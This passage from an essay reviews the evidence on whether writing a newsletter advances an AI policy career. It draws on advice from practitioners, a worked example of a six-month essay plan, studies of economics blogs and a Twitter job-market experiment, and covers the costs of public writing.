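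Miles Brundage (2024), who managed a policy research team at OpenAI when he wrote his advice, calls written output "the currency of AI policy and of AI policy careers". He thinks, based on what he says is anecdotal evidence, that the field has too many junior applicants who need supervision and too few senior people who can pursue good research alone. If he's right, a newsletter could help a junior applicant stand out, because writing one requires choosing questions and finishing pieces without a manager.

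Brundage recommends having a niche and writing in several formats, from social media posts to journal papers, because quick informal pieces get feedback sooner. He also stresses timing, since a paper that would have helped in January may be less useful in February. He suggests beginners without a big new idea could review a book, summarise a conference or comment on a news story.

The last of these suggestions is the most outdated. A short comment on the week's news now competes with dozens of others and is stale within days, but a summary of a conference that few people attended is still useful because readers can't easily find the information elsewhere.

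Most of the remaining disagreement is about what a newsletter is for. Brennan's schedule suits someone who wants paying subscribers, while getting a policy job takes a handful of pieces good enough to send to an employer. Brundage warns that different reasons for writing can conflict. Ball fits neither case neatly, because he posted as often as a professional but made every post free. He might also question the goal of a policy job, since he told The Cognitive Revolution in August 2025 that he hoped bright young people would mostly stay out of policy and start companies instead.

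Beginners can get support from blogging fellowships. The Roots of Progress Institute lists Dean Ball in its directory of fellows (*Dean Ball*), and Ball writes in *Biography* that he took part in the institute's blog-building programme in 2024, the year he launched Hyperdimensional. The magazine Asterisk has also run a blogging fellowship for people writing about AI. Such programmes can provide the deadlines and criticism that a solo author lacks, but admission is competitive and fellows still have to keep writing after the programme ends.

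### Digest or essay, now that AI can summarise

When Uuk began his digest, readers who wanted a summary of the week's AI policy news needed a person to write it. They can now ask a chatbot or sign up for a daily briefing like the AI Policy Institute's. A newcomer's digest has to compete with both, and with digests that readers already trust.

Essays face competition from AI too, but readers seem to want something different from them. Brennan urges new writers to use language models only for research and brainstorming, and never to compose posts. Anyone who wants to hear from a model can talk to one directly and get responses suited to their needs. Brennan also thinks that beginners develop a voice by slowly rearranging sentences, and would miss that practice if a model wrote for them. Some established authors do compose with models, but they already know what they want to sound like.

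Ball takes a similar view in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, from June 2026. He treats AI as a serious research partner but keeps it out of his prose, and he expects readers to keep valuing writing they trust a human wrote. His own writing would benefit if he is right. His forecast is also more plausible for essays than for digests, because someone checking whether a deadline has moved wants the right date and hardly cares who wrote it.

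A newcomer learns a great deal from reading fifty documents to find the six that matter. If a model does the reading, the digest may be just as good, but the newcomer learns much less from writing it.

A newcomer should usually write essays rather than a digest. The main exception is a digest built on material that other people and their AI tools can't easily get, such as notes from hearings that nobody transcribes or interviews with local officials. Good machine translation has made even ChinAI's formula of translating Chinese articles easier to imitate, though choosing which articles deserve attention still takes knowledge.

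A good essay is weaker evidence of its author's ability than it used to be, because an employer can't easily tell how much of it a model wrote. Interviewers will probably question authors closely about their posts, which should help those who did the thinking themselves.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a junior researcher wants a job working on how governments oversee AI companies and has four spare hours a week. Over 26 weeks she has 104 hours, about two and a half working weeks, which she could spend on a newsletter or on one substantial paper.

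She starts by narrowing the topic, because "AI policy" is far too broad and she would be competing with Ball. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws with similar transparency requirements for AI developers, as The Cognitive Revolution noted, so she decides to compare what companies disclose under them. The documents are public, but they are long and few people will read them all. The likely readers are also easy to list: state officials, legislative staff, company policy teams and perhaps a hundred researchers.

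Then she compares formats:

| Format | Hours per issue | Issues in 26 weeks | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly news comment | 4 | 26 | Too little time to find anything new |
| Fortnightly digest | 8 | 13 | Competes with AI summaries and established digests |
| Essay every four weeks | 16 | 6 | Few chances to get feedback |

She chooses the essays, which take 96 hours and leave eight for setting up the newsletter and checking with her employer that she may publish. For each essay, she spends nine hours on research, four on writing and one on corrections after an expert has read the draft. She spends the last two hours sending it, with a personal note, to ten people who might use it. Ball did this too, and it is the step beginners are most likely to skip. She also puts copies on a simple website, because Brennan finds Substack archives awkward to search.

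Before publishing anything, she writes down what would count as success after six months:

- She has published at least five of the six essays.
- Eight of the 60 people she wrote to have sent a substantive reply, and three have talked to her.
- Someone she didn't contact has used her work, for instance by citing it or inviting her to speak.
- She can answer questions about the three laws that she couldn't answer at the start.

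The list doesn't include subscriber numbers or a job offer. 80 of the right readers would be enough, and although Ball got a job offer within three months, he was writing to people he had spent a decade getting to know.

If she meets most of these targets, she carries on for another six months. If she publishes all six essays but hardly anyone replies, she should keep the format and change the topic or the people she writes to. If she manages only two or three essays, a regular newsletter probably doesn't suit her, and she could offer her best piece to an edited outlet such as AI Policy Bulletin.

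## How good is the evidence that public writing helps, and what does it cost?

Uuk, Toner and Ball all have enviable careers and started newsletters. Their examples show that a newsletter is compatible with a successful career, but not that it contributes to one. The more careful evidence comes from the job markets for economists and journalists, which differ somewhat from the one in AI policy. It suggests that attention from the right senior people helps a candidate a little. The evidence that writing a newsletter attracts that attention is weaker.

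### Why success stories prove so little

People who ask whether newsletters work usually look at the ones that survived. In 2021, Shira Zilberstein and a colleague mapped Substack for Columbia Journalism Review's *Digital Platforms and Journalistic Careers* (2022). By browsing the platform's topic categories, they found 2,686 active newsletters, with a median of 42 posts each. A general search turned up others with a median of only seven posts, the latest typically about two months old. It was reasonable to exclude these from a study of active newsletters, but someone browsing Substack for career inspiration also misses them, without realizing it.

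Able and well-connected people may also be more likely both to write newsletters and to get hired. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 junior researchers are outstanding, and that half of these write newsletters, compared with a tenth of the rest. Employers hire 60 percent of the outstanding researchers and 20 percent of the others, and never read newsletters. Then 34 percent of the writers get jobs, compared with 22 percent of the non-writers, even though the newsletters had no effect on hiring.

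*Social media promotion improves job market outcomes* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mentions in passing two studies of Twitter that hint at how much selection can distort the evidence. In AI and machine learning, papers endorsed by popular accounts later got two to three times the median citations of comparison papers. In a biology experiment, science communicators promoted some papers and not others, and the promoted papers got 12 percent more citations over three years, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The fields differ, so selection may not explain the whole gap between the two results, but the gap is still a good reason to discount any simple comparison between people who promote their work and people who don't.

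### What blogs did for economists

McKenzie and Özler (2011), in *The Impact of Economics Blogs*, tried three ways of measuring the effects of economics blogs. Both worked at the World Bank and wrote for the blog they used in their experiment, so they had some stake in the results.

One study covered 107 economics papers that had been out for at least three months when one of eight popular blogs linked to them. It compared each paper's readership in the month of the link with that paper's average over up to two years on either side. Readership was close to normal in the month before the link, so the bloggers weren't just noticing papers that had already become popular. An average paper in a leading series got about 10 abstract views and 4 downloads a month. A link from Chris Blattman's development blog brought roughly 95 extra views and 25 extra downloads, and a link from Paul Krugman brought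 about 450 extra views and 83 extra downloads.

A link from Krugman brought only brief attention to a 1997 paper on an 1888 tariff debate. Monthly views of its abstract rose from about three to 940, then fell back to about five.

These readers went to whoever had written the paper, who was not necessarily the blogger. Persuading Uuk or Clark to link to one good paper could help an unknown AI policy researcher more than months of building a subscriber list. A small specialist newsletter would be worth approaching too, because only 1 to 2 percent of visitors to the biggest blogs clicked through to an abstract, compared with about 4 percent on Blattman's.

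McKenzie and Özler then looked at reputation, comparing a ranking of the top 500 economists by citations and downloads with an earlier survey in which 299 American academic economists named the living economists they most admired. Among economists of similar rank, regular bloggers were about 43 percentage points more likely to be on the admired list, give or take 25 points. That is a large difference, since only 9 percent of the whole sample made the list.

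I would put little weight on this result, because the bloggers included Krugman, who had a Nobel prize and a *New York Times* column, and Steven Levitt, who had co-written the bestseller *Freakonomics*. In *The Impact of Blogs Part II*, a World Bank blog post about the result, McKenzie and Özler acknowledged that it was "only a correlation" and that media appearances and books could inflate it. They argued that the effect was too big for these to explain all of it, but a newspaper column and a bestseller can have big effects too.

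The 2011 abstract said that blogging boosts bloggers' reputations above those of economists with similar publication records. A revised draft, *The Impact of Economics Blogs* (McKenzie and Özler, 2012), leaves out that comparison. The abstract of the journal version, *Quantifying Some of the Impacts of Economics Blogs* (McKenzie and Özler, 2014), says only that blogging raises the blogger's profile. It also calls the evidence that readers learn anything "suggestive".

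The third test was a randomised experiment. In April 2011 McKenzie, Özler and two colleagues launched a World Bank blog called Development Impact. They chose about half of 619 graduate students and development workers at random and sent them two emails encouraging them to read it. Two months later, about 28 percent of those emailed were reading the blog, compared with 18 percent of the rest.

The emails did not clearly make the bloggers better known. In the follow-up survey, awareness of the two colleagues was 61 percent among people who did not get the emails and about one point higher among those who did. Among men, awareness was 11 points higher with the emails, but that result only just passed a lenient statistical test. With 445 respondents, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of five points, and two months is a short time to become known.

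The World Bank itself seemed to do better. People who got the emails rated its research 0.3 points higher on a ten-point scale. But only about a tenth of them were reading the blog because of the emails. If the blog caused the whole rise, it must have raised those readers' ratings by about three points, which is hard to believe when the average was already 7.7. In the emails, World Bank economists told recipients that they were "our most important audience", and this flattery alone may have improved opinions of the World Bank. Ratings of research at Harvard, Yale and MIT rose slightly more. McKenzie and Özler point out that those universities are known for the kind of research the blog covered.

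The experiment mildly supports think tanks publishing newsletters under their own name, but it provides very little evidence about whether a solo author will become known.

Many AI policy researchers care more about changing policy than about being admired. When McKenzie and Özler asked prominent bloggers for posts that had changed a policy, Levitt could think of "none where we actually did". One of the few clear successes was a post by David Roodman showing that the microlending website Kiva didn't work the way it implied. The *New York Times* covered the story and Kiva changed its site. Roodman's post uncovered a fact, so it was closer to journalism than to policy analysis.

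The survey of readers was more encouraging. Among people who read economics blogs, 44 percent of development field staff and 34 percent of World Bank operational economists said a post had changed their view of some policy in the past month, compared with 10 percent of assistant professors. The officials and congressional staff who work on AI probably resemble the field staff more than the professors, so good public writing may persuade them more often than it persuades academics.

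### An experiment with real job candidates

Qiu and colleagues studied careers more directly, by measuring job offers. In late 2022 they recruited 519 job-seeking economists, most of them new to the market. Each candidate wrote a tweet about their main research paper, and the team posted all the tweets from one account. The team then chose 247 candidates at random and asked 80 established economists to share those candidates' tweets with a short, neutral comment. A text-matching program paired each candidate with an economist who worked on similar topics, and the team adjusted some matches by hand.

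| Outcome | Average without promotion | Effect of promotion | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views of the tweet | 899 | +3,970 (441 percent) | Yes |
| Likes | 3.9 | +11.8 (303 percent) | Yes |
| First-round interviews | 16.6 | +1.2 | No |
| Campus visits | 5.4 | +1.1 | Yes |
| Job offers | 3.0 | +0.4 | Borderline |
| Job offers, women only | 3.0 | +0.9 | Yes |

An extra campus visit is a good result for one tweet, and about the same advantage candidates got from having at least one paper published or under revision at a journal. Many employers had already sent their interview invitations, which may explain why there was no effect on interviews.

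The result is less certain than it looks in the table. About a fifth of the candidates never reported how their job search went, and when the team allowed for the possibility that promotion affected who replied, they could no longer rule out that promotion had no effect on campus visits. The figure for women also needs to be replicated, because the wider group of underrepresented candidates, most of whom were women, showed no clear extra benefit. Extra offers give candidates more choice, but 92 percent of both groups had found a job by the final survey, with no clear difference in salary or satisfaction.

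Candidates in both groups wrote a tweet that went out from the same account, and only the senior economist's endorsement differed, so the experiment didn't test whether writing in public helps. Candidates whose endorser had an above-median citation count got 2.1 more campus visits than those with a less cited endorser. Having an endorser with more followers didn't help, and those candidates got fewer interviews. These results fit the contacts hypothesis better than the visibility one.

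Like the economics departments, AI policy employers have to pick from many applicants whose work they haven't read, so a newsletter could help if a respected researcher reads an issue and passes it on. But economics has a single annual hiring season in which many departments look at the same candidates, and an endorsement at the right moment can reach most of those departments. An AI policy researcher would need luck or repeated endorsements to reach as many employers, so I expect any single endorsement to have a smaller effect.

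### What journalists hope for

Zilberstein's 52 interviews with journalists who write newsletters are more relevant to a researcher with a Substack. Columbia Journalism Review sorts these journalists into people who use a newsletter to advance a conventional career, people who want it to replace one, and people who have lost a job and need something in the meantime.

Most AI policy researchers with newsletters resemble the first group. One early-career journalist wanted to propose a book but hadn't written enough about its subject, and she couldn't do most of that writing in her current job. She started a newsletter to have work to show publishers and future employers. Another wrote weekly about the media to establish himself as an authority on it, and advertised the outlets that had cited him. A breaking-news reporter used hers to practise the slower kind of writing her job left no time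 for.

These accounts of how a newsletter could help are believable, but the interviews mostly record what people hoped for. Zilberstein did not follow up to see who got the book deal, and she says the sample isn't representative. The accounts of failure may be more useful to anyone thinking of leaving a job. A laid-off veteran reporter's subscriptions stopped growing after a few months. A freelancer calculated that 500 people paying $5 a month would bring in $2,250 after Substack's cut, or about $281 a post at two posts a week. Interviewees said the writers who did best already had a large following when they joined.

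### What a newsletter costs

McKenzie and Özler concede that they couldn't measure the downsides of blogging, including the time it takes. A researcher who spends one day on each fortnightly issue gives up 26 days a year, or more than five working weeks. That's enough time to write a serious policy paper. Writing a newsletter can be part of the research, as when an essay later becomes a section of a paper, but this is much less true of summarizing news the author already knew. A researcher could check after three months how many issues have fed into other work, and count the newsletter as a separate job if none have.

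Publishing without an editor also means publishing more mistakes. One of Zilberstein's interviewees, who worked on audience engagement at a national publication, worried about accuracy when reporters pursue ambitious stories alone. Defenders reply that readers find errors quickly and authors can correct the web version within minutes, although the email has already gone out. McKenzie and Özler, for example, published their data and code so that readers could check their reputation result, and a reader's comment on their blog post gave them one of their few examples of a blog influencing policy. But the post is still online under a title saying that blogging enhances the blogger's reputation, years after the comparison behind that claim was removed from the paper. Asking one knowledgeable person to read each draft would prevent many errors and give the author a good reason to contact that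 person.

Audience capture, an author's drift towards saying what subscribers want to hear, is harder to notice. A culture writer told Zilberstein that some Substack authors stoke anger because it makes people subscribe. Others thought subscriptions made them more honest, since they no longer had to please advertisers. A salaried researcher with a free newsletter avoids most of the financial pressure, but can still see which posts do well. Uuk's most popular issue in late 2025, by a wide margin, was headed "Pause the AI Act?", and a writer could easily draw the wrong lesson from its success.

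In AI policy, a small audience may be more dangerous than a large one. Someone who writes mainly for the 80 people who might hire or fund them has a strong incentive not to annoy any of them, and may not notice their writing becoming timid because they won't lose subscribers over it. A useful check is whether the author has published anything in the past year that most of those readers would dispute.

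Public writing can also cause trouble with an employer. A think tank that is negotiating with a Senate office won't like it if one of its researchers attacks the senator's bill on Substack. Toner kept her speculative essays separate from her institution's work, which helps, but a disclaimer offers limited protection when everyone knows where the author works. Employers can also benefit from being tolerant, however. The World Bank let its four bloggers post without approval. In the email experiment, among people who wanted academic careers, those who got the emails rated World Bank staff as freer to write what they liked, by about half a point on a five-point scale. A researcher can use that argument when asking for permission, and should get the answer in writing before the first post.

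### When a public record hurts

Self-promotion can put employers off even in academia. Peter Rousseau, the secretary of the American Economic Association, made this point in a commentary on the Twitter experiment. Alvin Roth, one of the experiment's co-authors, reprinted the commentary in *Peter Rousseau comments on our field experiment involving the Econ job market* (2026). The risk is greater in politics, because a legislative aide speaks for an elected official and opponents can use the aide's old posts against that official. One careless paragraph could outweigh the benefit of many good essays. A writer's published record can also suit only one party, as Ball's suited the administration that hired him.

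Matt Beard, a former political staffer who now advises people on careers at 80,000 Hours, sums up his advice as "get good, be known" in *Your goal isn't really to get a job*. A reader asked whether this applies to policy staff, who are usually "seen and not heard". Beard replied that anyone hoping for a job in a legislator's office or a think tank should be careful about what they post online. Early on, he said, they should earn trust by doing assigned work well, even if it isn't on their favourite topic. He wrote that being known still matters a great deal in Washington, but it may mean being known to a smaller group "who can vouch for you directly".

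Beard also thinks that most people are too cautious, and that many hiring managers would rather read a thoughtful blog post than try to judge someone from a CV. Both pieces of advice can be right because they apply to different jobs. Research organisations hire people to come up with ideas, so they want to see examples, while congressional offices hire people to advance the member's ideas and mostly want to know that they are competent and discreet.

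Someone who hopes to work in Congress can reduce the risk by keeping her essays to explanations of how a law or technology works, and emailing them to a dozen people who know the subject instead of posting them. She will miss strangers who might have found her work, but she will still get practice, criticism and perhaps a few people willing to vouch for her. She should write each essay assuming that somebody will forward it.
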